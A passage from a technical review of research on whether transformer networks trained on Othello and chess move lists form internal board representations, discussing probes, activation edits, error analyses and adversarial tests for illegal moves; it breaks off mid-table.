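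The gap between pairs of boards with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones explains little of the networks' overall failure to distinguish boards. The scores for all pairs are almost identical to those for pairs with different legal moves, so pairs with the same legal moves must make up less than 1 percent of the total. Nearly all the missed distinctions are therefore between boards that allow different moves. Boards with the same legal moves are also often similar in other ways, so a tendency to give similar boards the same answer could produce the same gap.

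### Wrong boards with the right legal moves

In a second experiment, Vafa and colleagues tested board recovery more directly. They took networks they had pretrained on 1 million games and fine-tuned them to output the true board after each list of moves. During fine-tuning, they recorded how often the output board was right on every square and how often it allowed exactly the same moves as the true board. Mamba networks often failed to recover the full board, but the legal moves on their incorrect boards frequently matched those on the true board.

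How striking this result is depends on how often a wrong board would have the right legal moves by chance. On the left-hand board above, changing the colour of C5 or D5 leaves Black's legal moves unchanged, while changing the colour of any of the other eight discs adds or removes at least one move. On this board, then, a random error in the colour of one disc would leave the legal moves unchanged one time in five. Vafa and colleagues do not compare their result with such a baseline.

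The errors are also unlikely to be random. In the left-hand game, C5 changed colour three times and D5 twice, more than any other disc. Discs in the middle of a group can flip often, which makes them hard to track, and in this position they are also the ones whose colour does not affect the legal moves. If this is common, a network that computes the colour of every disc could make most of its errors on such discs without any bias towards the legal set.

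Still, a network trained only to predict next moves might be expected to neglect such discs. The experiment fits that expectation, though it does not establish that the training objective causes the errors. It also shows how a network could have a wrong internal board and still predict legal moves nearly all the time. Such a network is wrong about D5 only if it represents the board itself rather than something coarser.

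### The original network and the fine-tuned one

Fine-tuning changes the network's weights and trains it on a new task, so a fine-tuned network may output a wrong board even if the original represented that board correctly. The original may also have coded the discs as "mine" and "yours", in which case the fine-tuned network would need to learn a conversion before it could output black and white.

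Vafa and colleagues could reply that this adaptation is what they study. They define a foundation model as a learning algorithm that takes a dataset and returns a prediction function, and they ask whether that algorithm favours functions of the board. They also object that probing a fixed network does not show which information the network uses.

That objection is weaker for Othello than for most domains, because the editing experiments show that networks trained on random games use the board to choose moves, at least in ordinary positions. These networks could still fail to use the board when they learn arbitrary labels from 100 examples.

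MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), an article about the study, claims more than the experiments support. It reports that the models predict the legal moves accurately but do badly at inferring the overall arrangement of pieces, including those currently blocked from play. This fairly describes the fine-tuned networks' output, but linear probes on networks with frozen weights get about 99.5 percent of squares right, or 0.3 wrong squares per board.

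That accuracy is too high for a network that keeps only what the next legal moves require. An average position has about 30 discs. If one disc in five were irrelevant to the legal moves, as on the left-hand board, and the network had no information about those discs, a probe would have to guess six colours and get about three wrong. The actual number of errors is a tenth of that. The estimate is rough because it rests on a single small position, but the frozen networks clearly encode many discs that don't affect the next move.

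*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* reports that the board decoded from a frozen network is very accurate in every layer until some point in the game, then becomes less accurate. The inductive bias probe uses only the first ten moves, when the decoded board should be most accurate. Its low scores therefore probably reflect how fine-tuning uses the board rather than a lack of information about it.

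The comparison is also limited because the frozen networks had eight layers and learnt from 20 million games, while the networks in the reconstruction test had different designs and learnt from 1 million. The probes also learnt from far more labelled boards than the 100 examples in each round of the bias test. Vafa and colleagues report no linear probe of their own networks before fine-tuning. Such a probe could show whether the squares that are wrong after fine-tuning were already wrong in the original network. If they were, editing those squares before fine-tuning would show whether the original network used them to predict later moves.

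## Early chess models questioned through unfinished moves

Chess notation lets researchers test, without a probe or further training, whether a network tracks the board. They give the network the moves of a game and the first half of the next move, then check whether the second half it predicts is legal on the true board. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues developed this test in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2022), which they first released in 2021, before the first Othello study. Balogh and Jelasity still used its notation and tokenizer in 2026.

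### Where the piece on f1 can go

Players usually write a bishop's move to b5 as Bb5, which names the piece and where it lands but not where it started. Toshniwal and colleagues used UCI, a notation common in chess software, in which the same move is f1b5. The network reads this as two tokens, f1 and b5. UCI doesn't name the piece being moved, so the network has to infer what is on f1 from the earlier moves.

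In the researchers' example, a game opens e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, and White moves next. Capital letters mark the white pieces (N is a knight).

```
    a b c d e f g h
8   r . b q k b n r
7   p p p p . p p .
6   . . n . . . . p
5   . . . . p . . .
4   . . . P P . . .
3   . . . . . N . .
2   P P P . . P P P
1   R N B Q K B . R
```

The researchers add the token f1 and take the network's most probable next token as its prediction. The bishop on f1 can legally move to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. If the network predicts g1, it may be representing the wrong piece on f1, because a bishop cannot move sideways. If it predicts g2, the direction is right for a bishop, but White's own pawn is on that square, so the network may not be representing the pawn.

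Both answers could also come from common patterns in the training games. White often advances the g-pawn one square and then plays the bishop from f1 to g2, so g2 often follows f1 in move lists. A network that had learned only this pattern could give the same answer as one that represented g2 as empty.

A second kind of prompt tests whether a network can locate a piece. After the same six moves, the letter N is added, and the network must give the starting square of a knight move. Both b1 and f3 are correct, but c6 would be wrong because the knight there is Black's. This test works only on networks trained with piece letters.

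Each kind of prompt has two versions, one about the piece the player actually moved next and one about a different piece, chosen at random from those that could legally move.

### More games, more legal answers

Toshniwal and colleagues trained twelve-layer networks from scratch on 15,000, 50,000 and 200,000 games from a database of good-quality play. They tested each network on 1,000 positions that arose after 51 to 100 moves, counting White's and Black's moves separately. None of the move lists leading to these positions occurred in the training games, and they never prompted the networks about a pawn.

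In some training runs, the researchers also put the letter of the moving piece before randomly chosen moves, 25 percent of them in the two smaller training sets and 15 percent in the largest. The test games for these runs had no letters. In a third group of runs, every move had its letter in both training and testing. The table gives the percentage of destination squares that were legal.

| Piece letters | Piece asked about | 15,000 games | 50,000 games | 200,000 games |
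|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Moved next | 74.0 | 92.9 | 97.7 |
| None | Another | 65.5 | 85.8 | 91.9 |
| Some training moves | Moved next | 88.4 | 94.9 | 97.0 |
| Some training moves | Another | 80.4 | 87.9 | 93.1 |
| All moves, also in testing | Moved next | 87.0 | 94.7 | 98.2 |
| All moves, also in testing | Another | 78.8 | 88.3 | 95.2 |

The number of training games mattered far more than the size of the network. Without piece letters, a larger, 24-layer network gave a legal answer 67.8 percent of the time after 15,000 games and 98.2 percent after 200,000.

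The networks did worse on pieces that the player had not chosen to move. This lends some support to the training-games reading, because whether a strong player would want to move a piece should not matter if the answer depends only on an internal board. But king moves are easy to get wrong, and kings make up 32 percent of the questions about these pieces, compared with 13 percent of the questions about pieces the player did move.

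The networks were also less reliable beyond their first choice. When the bishop has five legal squares, for example, one can check how many of the network's five most probable squares are legal. For the network trained on 200,000 games without letters, this share averaged 85.6 percent for the piece moved next, while the first choice was legal 97.7 percent of the time. Toshniwal and colleagues attribute the difference to the training games, which contain sensible moves rather than every legal move.

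Including occasional piece letters in the training games helped most when there were few games. With 15,000 games, the letters lowered the network's perplexity on ordinary games from 23.6 to 15.9. Perplexity is $e^{L}$, where $L$ is the average loss per move. It is the number of equally likely moves that would give the same uncertainty. With 200,000 games, perplexity fell only from 7.7 to 7.4 and the share of legal answers hardly changed, evidently because the network had already learnt most of the same information from the moves alone.

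The networks trained with occasional letters were also good at locating pieces. When asked about the kind of piece that the player moved next, they named a square with a movable piece of that kind 91.3 percent of the time after training on 15,000 games, and every time after 200,000. When asked about another kind of piece that the player could have moved, they were right 89.3 and 99.6 percent of the time. The questions left out pawns, the opponent's pieces and any piece that could not legally move, so a network could answer all of them correctly and still misplace the pawn that blocks a bishop or the enemy rook that gives check.

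### Four kinds of illegal answer

The published paper mentions an error analysis only briefly. Toshniwal's doctoral thesis, *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022), gives the full analysis and sorts illegal destination squares into four kinds.

| Kind of error | Example | What could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachable | f1 to c3, which no piece can do in one move | The geometry of moves |
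| Wrong movement for the piece ("syntax") | A bishop goes from f1 to g1 | The piece on the starting square, or how it moves |
| Blocked path | A bishop goes from e4 to b7 although a pawn stands on c6 | The blocking piece, or the rule that pieces cannot jump |
| King left in check ("pseudo-legal") | The black king is in check, and the queen on c8 goes to c6 when only c7 is legal | The attacking piece or the king's square, or the rule about check |

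For every network, fewer than five in 1,000 answers were unreachable squares. The next table shows the other errors per 1,000 prompts for the networks trained without letters, with each error's share of all illegal answers in brackets.

| Piece asked about | Kind of error | 15,000 games | 50,000 games | 200,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved next | Wrong movement | 168 (65%) | 16 (23%) | 1 (4%) |
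| Moved next | Blocked path | 48 (18%) | 30 (42%) | 10 (43%) |
| Moved next | King left in check | 40 (15%) | 25 (35%) | 12 (52%) |
| Another | Wrong movement | 173 (50%) | 15 (11%) | 4 (5%) |
| Another | Blocked path | 90 (26%) | 54 (38%) | 26 (32%) |
| Another | King left in check | 80 (23%) | 72 (51%) | 49 (60%) |

With few training games, most errors are moves that the piece cannot make. These nearly disappear with more games, while moves through blocked paths and moves that ignore a check decline much more slowly. Toshniwal points out that the last two kinds depend on the locations of several pieces, which the network has to work out from the move list.

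### Which errors suggest a wrong board

When a network moves a piece incorrectly, it may have the wrong piece on the starting square, or it may not have learnt how the piece moves. Feldman and Bucchiarone (2020), in *Navigating Human Language Models with Synthetic Agents*, found clear cases of the latter. They further trained GPT-2, a language model pretrained on web pages, on about 23,000 chess games rewritten as English sentences such as "White moves pawn from e2 to e4". They then had it write short fragments of games and checked whether each move suited the piece named in the fragment.

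Of 156,316 moves, 503 were illegal, or 0.32 percent. The rate was 2.04 percent for queens, 0.35 percent for bishops, 0.15 percent for knights, 0.13 percent for rooks, 0.10 percent for kings and 0.03 percent for pawns. With a sixteenth of the text, 63 percent of bishop moves were illegal, but only 0.06 percent of rook moves were. Feldman and Bucchiarone suggest that the bishop is harder to learn because its moves change both the letter and the number of the square, while a rook's move changes only one. The text names the piece, so none of these errors can come from a wrong piece on the starting square. The test doesn't cover blocked paths or checks, so 0.32 percent is not comparable to the other illegal-move rates.

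The chess networks of Toshniwal and colleagues seem to have had the opposite problem. When every move included its piece letter, so that the prompt identified the piece, wrong movements fell from 168 to 1 in 1,000, even with only 15,000 training games. That network must have learned how the pieces move. When only some training moves had letters and the test prompts had none, there were 20 such errors, so the network had also learned from the letters to track which piece was where. Most of the 168 errors therefore probably arose because the network represented the wrong piece on the starting square, which makes them the best candidates for wrong-board errors in this study.

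Piece letters did not reduce blocked paths. With 15,000 games, occasional letters raised the number of blocked paths from 48 to 58, but a network that gets more movements right also produces more answers that another piece could block. Among answers that matched how the piece can move, about 6 percent were blocked with or without the letters, so identifying the moving piece evidently does not help the network detect pieces in its path.

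Blocked paths are most common for pieces that move far. When the prompt asked about a piece other than the one moved next, the network trained on 200,000 games without letters ran into another piece in 17 of 267 answers for rooks and 1 of 284 for kings. The illegal moves were also longer on average than the legal ones. This pattern doesn't show whether the network's board is missing a piece or the network fails to apply a rule, because long moves make both errors more likely. A long move is more likely to cross a square that the network's board has wrong, and it also gives a network that has the right board but checks paths unreliably more squares to check.

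An ignored check is the likeliest sign of a rule not applied. The king, the attacker and the piece in the prompt can all be on the right squares, and the network may still fail to work out that the king is under attack. The notation does not mark checks. Toshniwal broke down these errors for the same network:

| Situation | Errors, piece moved next | Errors, another piece |
|---|---|---|
| In check, prompt asks about the king | 1 of 27 | 2 of 20 |
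| In check, prompt asks about a different piece | 7 of 26 | 16 of 33 |
| Not in check, prompt asks about the king | 4 of 101 | 31 of 296 |
| Not in check, prompt asks about a different piece | 0 of 835 | 0 of 619 |

The network did worst when it was prompted to move a piece other than the king while the king was in check. That piece has to block the attack or capture the attacker, and usually only one or two squares will do. When prompted to move the king, the network usually moved it to safety, but this doesn't show that it had the attacker in the right place, because a king can often escape by luck.

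The zeros in the last row are also weaker evidence than they seem. A piece is pinned if moving it would expose its own king to check. Most positions contain no pinned piece, and the researchers only asked about pieces that had a legal move, which excludes every pinned knight.

Positions in check are uncommon in real games. They made up 53 of the 989 cases in the first column, so the training games probably contained far fewer replies to check than ordinary moves. Under the training-games explanation, this shortage could mean that the network learnt the rule about check poorly, whether or not it tracks the pieces correctly.

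Because the prompt supplies the starting square, this method cannot reveal attempts to move from an empty square or to move an opponent's piece. Balogh and Jelasity, whose networks chose whole moves, added an error class for each. The networks' most common errors fell into two other classes. One covers attempts to move a piece that has no legal move, for instance because it is blocked or cannot stop a check. The other is a mixed class that includes jumps over other pieces and invalid castling. Errors in both classes could come from a wrong board state or a misapplied rule.

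### Longer games

Toshniwal does not break down the errors by game length, so it is unclear whether they become more common as a game goes on. A related experiment limited the attention in each layer to the latest 50 tokens, or about 25 moves. For the piece moved next, the share of legal answers fell from 74.0 to 69.5 percent in networks trained on 15,000 games and from 92.9 to 86.0 percent in those trained on 50,000. The networks therefore benefit from direct access to early moves.

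With 200,000 games, the limited network's reported figure is 95.8 percent, but this is probably a copying mistake. All five of its scores are identical to those of the Performer, a different design, and they match the Performer's error counts.

The drop does not show that the networks lack an internal board. As in the Othello networks, the early layers processing one move cannot use a board that a late layer completed at the previous move. A transformer may therefore have to go back to the earlier moves even if it builds a full board every time.

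### Wrong answers without a wrong board

A network can give an answer that fits a wrong board without representing that board. Suppose a bishop has moved from f1 to b5, and researchers later prompt the network with b5 as the start of an unfinished move. The network can find the last move that ended on b5, see that it started on f1, and recall that a bishop starts the game there. This identifies the piece without an internal board of 64 squares. If the network makes a mistake in tracing the piece back, it may move the bishop like a rook, even though it has no internal board with a rook on b5.

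Searching for pieces one at a time, without a full internal board, would also explain why the network still moves pieces through blocked paths and ignores checks, since avoiding these errors requires finding several pieces at once. But a network with a full board and a few wrong squares would show the same pattern, because avoiding them depends on more squares being right. The error counts therefore don't distinguish between the two explanations.

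Asking about several pieces in the same position would help distinguish an error in the network's internal board from a faulty local rule. If the internal board is missing a pawn, the network should allow new moves for every piece whose path crosses that square. If it does so for only one piece, a faulty local rule is more likely. Toshniwal and colleagues asked about two pieces in each of their 1,000 positions, but they do not report whether the errors were consistent.

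Legal answers have the same weakness. On the board above, b5 is a legal reply to f1 even if the network's internal board state is missing the pawn on g2.

Toshniwal's thesis also describes a case where a probe and a behavioural test disagree. Earlier researchers had trained probes on a network that continues short texts about mixing coloured liquids in beakers, and concluded that it tracks each beaker's contents. Toshniwal tested the network's predictions instead and found that they reflected the contents little better than chance. The next step for chess was to look for the board in the activations. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) did this with networks whose moves were legal at least 99.6 percent of the time.

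## A chess model trained on human games

For *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Adam Karvonen trained two networks on 16 million human games from Lichess, a free chess site. One has eight layers and about 25 million weights, and the other has 16 layers and about 50 million. Both read games in standard chess notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and predict the next character rather than the next move. This notation names the piece and its destination but seldom its starting square, so a network that tracks the board has to work out which square the piece left.

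The smaller network's moves were legal 99.6 percent of the time and the larger one's 99.8 percent. Copying whole games can't explain this, because each of 100 sampled games differed from every training game by the tenth turn. Against the weakest level of Stockfish, a chess engine, the smaller network scored 46 percent and the larger one 64 percent, with draws counting as half a win.

Even such low error rates add up over a game. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) retrained ten copies of Karvonen's larger network, each on the games of one grandmaster, and had them play against Stockfish at its weakest level. Depending on the copy, the network made no illegal moves in about 78 to 87 percent of games. If the network makes 45 moves in a typical game, its illegal move rate is 0.3 to 0.6 percent per move. At the original network's rate of 0.2 percent, about 91 percent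 of games of that length would have no illegal moves by the network.

### About half a wrong square per position

Karvonen's blog post *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (2024) reports that a linear probe classified 99.2 percent of squares correctly over 10,000 games, or about half a square wrong per position on average. The later paper gives 99.1 percent for the smaller network and 99.6 percent for the larger one, or averages of 0.6 and 0.3 wrong squares. The same kind of probe classified about 75 percent of squares correctly on untrained networks. The probe chooses among 13 possible contents per square. Karvonen trained separate probes for White's and Black's turns, so they can use the "mine" and "yours" coding found in Othello.

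A reader of the post pointed out that if 99.2 percent of squares are right, as few as half of all boards could be entirely right. That would require every error to fall on a different board. In chess, errors probably often come in pairs, because a probe that shows a knight on its old square will also tend to show its new square as empty. If all errors came in pairs, about three boards in four would be entirely right. Karvonen doesn't report how many boards were entirely right.

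The paper shows which pieces the probes decode worst. The table gives F1 scores (maximum 1). "Own" pieces belong to the player to move.

| Piece | 8 layers, own | 8 layers, opponent's | 16 layers, own | 16 layers, opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King | 0.998 | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.983 |
| Queen | 0.992 | 0.986 | 0.998 | 0.986 |
| Rook | 0.986 | 0.973 | 0.995 | 0.987 |
| Bishop | 0.994 | 0.985 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
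| Knight | 0.991 | 0.986 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| Pawn | 0.997 | 0.980 | 0.994 | 0.997 |

The opponent's pieces score lower than the player's own in eleven of the twelve comparisons. One possible reason is that the opponent has just moved, so the newest change on the board usually involves an opponent's piece. Another is that the player always moves one of their own pieces, while many of the opponent's pieces don't affect the move. In the smaller network, rooks score lowest on both sides, perhaps because the notation for castling doesn't name the rook's square. But the opponent's pawns probably account for more of that network's wrong squares, because there are far more pawns than rooks.

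Karvonen does not break the errors down by square or by stage of the game, but a later study hints that the stage may matter. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, trained a twelve-layer network on 94 million Lichess games written as pairs of squares, such as "e2e4". Its top prediction was illegal only about 0.1 percent of the time, but their best linear probes got 95 percent of squares right, or about three wrong squares per board. They took activations from the last few tokens of each game, when the position differs most from the starting one, so the board may become harder to decode as the game goes on. They probably also trained their probes on fewer positions than Karvonen did, which could also explain the lower accuracy.

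As in Othello, wrong squares are much more common than illegal moves. Neither study reports whether the illegal moves would be legal on the decoded board, and Karvonen's post leaves the causes of illegal moves and wrong boards to future work. Davis and colleagues report that most of their network's illegal first choices occur immediately after a pawn promotion. They attribute this to the rarity of promotions, which account for only about one in a thousand tokens. That fits the training-games explanation but doesn't show what goes wrong inside the network. The network might still represent a pawn where a queen now stands. It might also lose its place in the move list, because a promotion adds a third token to a move that normally has two, much as a pass in Othello disrupts the alternation of players.

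### Removing a piece from the internal board

To test whether the networks use the board that the probe reads, Karvonen deleted from it the piece that the network's most probable move would have moved. Deleting a random piece would have shown little, because the network's most probable moves would usually have remained legal. If the most probable move was c2 to c3, the edit subtracted the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2", at a fixed strength, from the activations in several middle layers. The list of moves stayed the same. Karvonen then drew five moves at random from the network's predictions in each of 5,000 positions and checked whether they were legal on the true board and on a board without the piece.

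| Network | Edit | Legal on the true board | Legal without the piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | No | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers | Yes | 81.8% | 90.4% |
| 16 layers | No | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers | Yes | 85.4% | 92.0% |

The baseline is about 41 percent because the unedited network often predicts moves by other pieces. The edit removed 87 percent of the larger network's moves that were illegal on the board without the piece, and 84 percent of the smaller one's.

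The content of c2 must feed into the moves of other pieces as well as the pawn's own, as the wrong-board reading requires. After the edit, 14.6 percent of the larger network's moves were illegal on the true board, compared with 8 percent on the board without the pawn. At least 6.6 percent of its moves were therefore legal only if the pawn was gone. An example would be a queen moving from d3 to c2, which the pawn had occupied. If the edit only suppressed the pawn's own moves, the remaining moves should still have been legal on the true board.

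The edit's effect depends strongly on the layer. When Karvonen edited one layer of the smaller network at a time, the share of moves that were legal without the piece rose from 8 percent in the first layer to 86 percent in the fifth, then fell to 43 percent in the last. The baseline was 41 percent, so the edit evidently disrupted the network in the first layer and changed almost nothing in the last. This matters for later work because Balogh and Jelasity, whose adversarial games raise doubts about the board's causal role, trained their probes on the last layer.

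Even the best fixed edits left 8 to 10 percent of moves illegal. In the follow-up post *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen says it is hard to tell whether the editing method is too crude or the network's internal board state is inaccurate. Some evidence points to the method. When Karvonen tried many edit strengths in each position and looked for one that gave legal moves, about 98 percent of moves were legal. Choosing the strength after seeing the result inflates this figure, but the improvement suggests that the right strength differs between positions.

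The edit also affected squares it was not meant to change. After Karvonen deleted the pawn on c2, the probe's readings for the other white pawns became less distinct. If the network no longer fully represented another pawn, it might have moved a piece through that pawn's square. Karvonen would count this as a failed edit, although the move would fit the board the network now represented.

### What the failed edits leave undecided

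Davis and colleagues repeated the test with about half a million edits, all within the first 35 tokens of a game. Instead of drawing moves at random, they added up the probability that the network gave to legal continuations. Without an edit, this total averaged 99.7 percent when legality was judged on the true board and 41.0 percent when it was judged on the board without the piece. Editing with a linear probe raised the second figure to 88.8 percent. Their abstract calls this an 88 percent success rate, but it is an average probability, not the share of edits that succeeded. On average, an edit left about 11 percent of the probability on illegal moves, and most edits may have left some there.

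Two controls show that the direction of the edit matters. A random vector of the same length left the network's first choice unchanged in 98.75 percent of cases, while the probe's vector did so in 0.05 percent. Davis and colleagues also added the network's activations from six tokens later in the same game. The probability of legal moves then fell to 55 percent on the original board and was 62 percent on the later one, presumably because the edit mixed the two positions.

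The researchers also changed several squares at once. After e2e4 d7d5, the network gave 76 percent of its probability to capturing the pawn on d5. They then edited the board to put Black's pawns on d7 and e5, as if Black had answered e7e5, which leaves White's pawn on e4 without a legal move. After the edit, the network gave almost no probability to moving that pawn and 76 percent to moving the pawn on d2. Moving the d2 pawn is legal, but people most often move the knight from g1 after e2e4 e7e5. In this example, at least, the edited network seems to have tracked which moves were legal better than it predicted what people usually play.

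Edits based on the dictionary entries of sparse autoencoders had almost no effect. The probability of legal moves on the board without the piece stayed close to the 41 percent measured with no edit. Probes trained on the autoencoders' output also read the board less accurately, getting at most 88 percent of squares right, compared with 95 percent for probes trained directly on the activations.

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) also found that autoencoders were worse than linear probes for reading the board. The researchers counted a dictionary entry as a sign of, say, a knight on f3 if a knight was there at least 95 percent of the time when the entry was active. The board they assembled from such entries had an F1 score of 0.85, compared with 0.98 for linear probes. When they used only the best single entry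 for each piece on each square, the average score was 0.48. Most of the board can therefore be read from the dictionary, but not from one entry for each piece on each square.

Davis and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder learns whichever entries reconstruct the activations efficiently, and that these need not correspond to pieces. Their comparison also shows why a failed edit is weak evidence that a model has no internal board. The autoencoder edits failed on the same network in which linear edits worked, so the failure was due to the editing method.

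The remaining failures of the linear edits may occur because the probe's direction is slightly off, because later layers restore the piece from the list of moves, or because the network chooses some moves without using its internal board. The strength of the edit may also be wrong. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, found that it should decrease exponentially with the length of the input, whereas the larger study used one setting throughout. Decoding the whole board after each failed edit, and checking whether the model's illegal move is legal on that decoded board, could help separate these causes. Neither Karvonen nor Davis and colleagues report doing this.

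Davis and colleagues also tested whether the network represents a position the same way when different lists of moves lead to it. Activations for the same position were more similar than activations for random pairs, and the gap in cosine similarity grew from 0.04 at the input to 0.70 after the last layer. The researchers conclude that the representation does not depend on which moves led to the position. The result supports a weaker claim, because lists that lead to the same position usually share many moves, so their activations would be similar even if the network did not represent the board. A stricter test would compare these lists with lists that lead to positions differing by a single piece.

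### An estimate of the players' strength

Human games contain information about the players' skill, which random games lack. A strong player and a beginner choose different moves in the same position, so a network can predict moves better if it estimates how strong the players are. Karvonen looked for such an estimate using a linear probe on the network's activations between turns 25 and 35. The probe classified White's Elo rating, the usual measure of playing strength, as below 1550 or above 2050. It was right 88.6 percent of the time on the smaller network and 90.5 percent on the larger one, compared with about 70 percent on untrained networks.

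This estimate is what the training-games reading would lead one to expect, but it does not replace a board. If $k$ stands for a level of strength and $B(s)$ for the position after the list $s$, a good prediction has roughly the form

$$p(m \mid s) \approx \sum_k P(k \mid s)\, p(m \mid B(s), k).$$

Suppose half of weak players but only 5 percent of strong ones fall into a certain trap. A network that estimates an 80 percent chance that the player is weak should give the losing move a probability of 41 percent. If the estimate is 20 percent, the move should get 14 percent. The legal moves are the same in both cases, because the rules do not depend on strength. The network still needs some way to determine which moves the position allows, and a mistaken estimate of strength cannot by itself make an illegal move the right prediction.

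The network may need the board state to estimate a player's strength. For example, a queen's capture on f7 may be checkmate if another piece protects the queen, or it may lose the queen. Consistent with this, the board state is most accurate after layer 6 of 8 in the smaller network and layer 12 of 16 in the larger one, while the strength estimate is most accurate at the end. Karvonen suggests that the network computes the board state and a range of possible moves, and that the strength estimate then influences which move it selects.

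A chess network can play bad moves even when it represents the position well. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2, which predicts human moves from the position and the players' ratings. The study used positions in which the network blundered when given a low rating and found the best move when given a high one. Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, were about 96 percent accurate, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating. Retraining only the output layer raised the share of best moves at the lowest ratings from 14.4 to 82.8 percent, so the network had evidently retained the information needed for a better move. Because Maia-2 receives the board as input, the study does not show whether a network that sees only moves can compute the board from them.

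### Games that start with random moves

Karvonen also let the networks play from positions reached by 20 random moves. The larger network's score against Stockfish fell from 70 to 17 percent. Its internal board state may fail in unfamiliar positions, or it may continue the game as the kind of player who would make such moves. The strength probe classified 99.4 percent of 4,000 games with random openings as games by weak players.

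To edit the network's estimate of player strength, Karvonen then took the difference between its average activations in 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, and either added it to the network's activations or subtracted it. The table gives the network's score against the weakest level of Stockfish.

| Start | Network | No edit | Towards strong | Towards weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
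| Standard | 8 layers | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| Standard | 16 layers | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 8 layers | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |
| After 20 random moves | 16 layers | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

After random openings, the edit towards strong play recovered about half of the networks' lost performance. In Karvonen's control, a stronger level of Stockfish scored 81.2 percent against a weaker one with or without random openings, so such openings do not in general push scores towards an even result. The recovery suggests that at least part of the networks' weak play is an imitation of weak players. Karvonen leaves open whether the half that was not recovered reflects poor generalisation or an imperfect edit.

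These scores measure how well the networks play, not whether their moves are legal. Karvonen checked that more than 98 percent of moves stayed legal under the edits to playing strength, but the rate of illegal moves could still have been up to ten times the larger network's usual rate. Karvonen does not report how accurate the decoded board is after a random opening.

Another experiment makes it likely that the board does get worse. Walker and Lyons (*Chess-World-Model*, 2026) trained networks on 10 million Lichess games to output the full position after every move, including castling rights and move counters. Their largest transformer, with six layers and about 37 million weights, got 99.96 percent of positions entirely right in new human games but only 72.9 percent in games of random legal moves. Much of this drop could come from length, because the random games averaged 328 moves and the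 human ones 69. When Walker and Lyons cut the random games to human lengths, their four largest networks, each of a different design, still got 1 to 3.4 percent of positions wrong, compared with at most 0.05 percent in human games.

Every move in the random games also occurred somewhere in the training games, so the networks failed on unfamiliar combinations of familiar moves. They had learnt ways of updating the board that work better on play like that in their training games, even though training rewarded only a correct board. Training a network only to predict moves puts less pressure on it to represent such positions correctly. In these cases, the training-games reading and the wrong-board reading could both be true.

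### Why chess fared better than championship Othello

Karvonen's networks learned an accurate board from games that people played to win. It had been unclear whether a network could do this, because the Othello network trained on championship games learned a poor one.

| | Chess, 8 layers | Championship Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Training games | 16 million | About 112,000 |
| Weights | About 25 million | About 25 million |
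| Illegal moves | 0.4% | 5.17% |
| Wrong squares per decoded board | 0.6 | 6.0 |

Network size cannot explain the difference, since both networks have eight layers of the same width. Doubling the number of layers cut the chess network's errors by about half, a small change compared with the tenfold gap in wrong squares.

Karvonen suspected that the Othello network was trained on too few games, and the earlier chess networks of Toshniwal and colleagues support this. Interpolating between their results for 50,000 and 200,000 games without piece letters gives about 4 percent illegal answers at 112,000 games, close to the rate in championship Othello. The comparison is rough, because the chess prompts supplied the starting square and the networks had a different design. Still, it suggests that a chess network trained on so few games would also make many illegal moves.

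Several other differences favour chess. Most chess moves change only two squares, while an Othello move can turn discs in several directions. Chess notation also names the moving piece and marks captures and checks, so the text contains information about the board. Lichess players vary widely in strength, which exposes the network to a broader range of positions than championship play would. Li and colleagues also read the Othello board with a probe that classified discs as black or white, which may have overstated that network's errors.

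The amount of data is probably the main cause, but no experiment has isolated it. One could train Karvonen's smaller network on 112,000 of the same Lichess games and probe it again. If it had several wrong squares per board, the shortage of games would explain most of the gap. If it still had fewer than one, the cause would have to be the game, the notation or the players.

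## Chess models led into illegal moves by legal play

A network that plays legal moves 99.8 percent of the time in ordinary games may still often play illegal ones in positions that those games rarely reach. Balogh and Jelasity looked for such positions by having chess networks play against opponents that chose legal moves to provoke an illegal reply. They also checked whether the illegal replies were legal on the decoded board, a comparison that the earlier Othello and chess studies did not report.

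The 24 networks each have 12 layers and about 86 million weights. One was trained for every combination of six sets of games and four training objectives. Three of the sets contain 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random legal games, respectively. The other three contain, respectively, 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games in which Stockfish plays White against engines of varying strength, and 16 million human games from Lichess. No game is longer than 150 moves, counting White's and Black's moves separately.

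One of the four training objectives is ordinary next-move prediction. Another, the distribution objective, trains the network to spread its probability evenly over all squares that hold a movable piece, and then over that piece's legal destinations. This way, the network learns from every legal move in a position, not just the one played. The other two objectives each add a linear board probe to one of these and train it together with the network.

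### Soundness and the five opponents

Let $W(s)$ be the legal set after the list of moves $s$, and $m(s)$ the network's most probable move. The network is sound if

$$m(s) \in W(s) \quad \text{for every legal list } s \text{ with } W(s) \neq \varnothing.$$

A network is sound if it never chooses an illegal move, even if it overlooks some legal ones. Balogh and Jelasity chose this standard because learning to produce only legal sequences is possible in theory, whereas no method can learn from examples alone to accept exactly the legal sequences, even for simple formal languages.

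On test games, the networks trained on the three largest sets chose a legal move 99.75 to 99.98 percent of the time. Those trained on 500,000 games did so 94.65 to 96.71 percent of the time. None of the 24 networks reached 100 percent, so ordinary test games are enough to show that all of them are unsound. Testing them against the opponents measures how easily legal play can lead a network into an error.

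Each contest starts with ten moves from a training game. The opponent then plays White, and the network responds with its most probable move until it fails or the game ends. The contests use 1,000 different openings and five opponents.

| Opponent | Which of its legal moves it plays |
|---|---|
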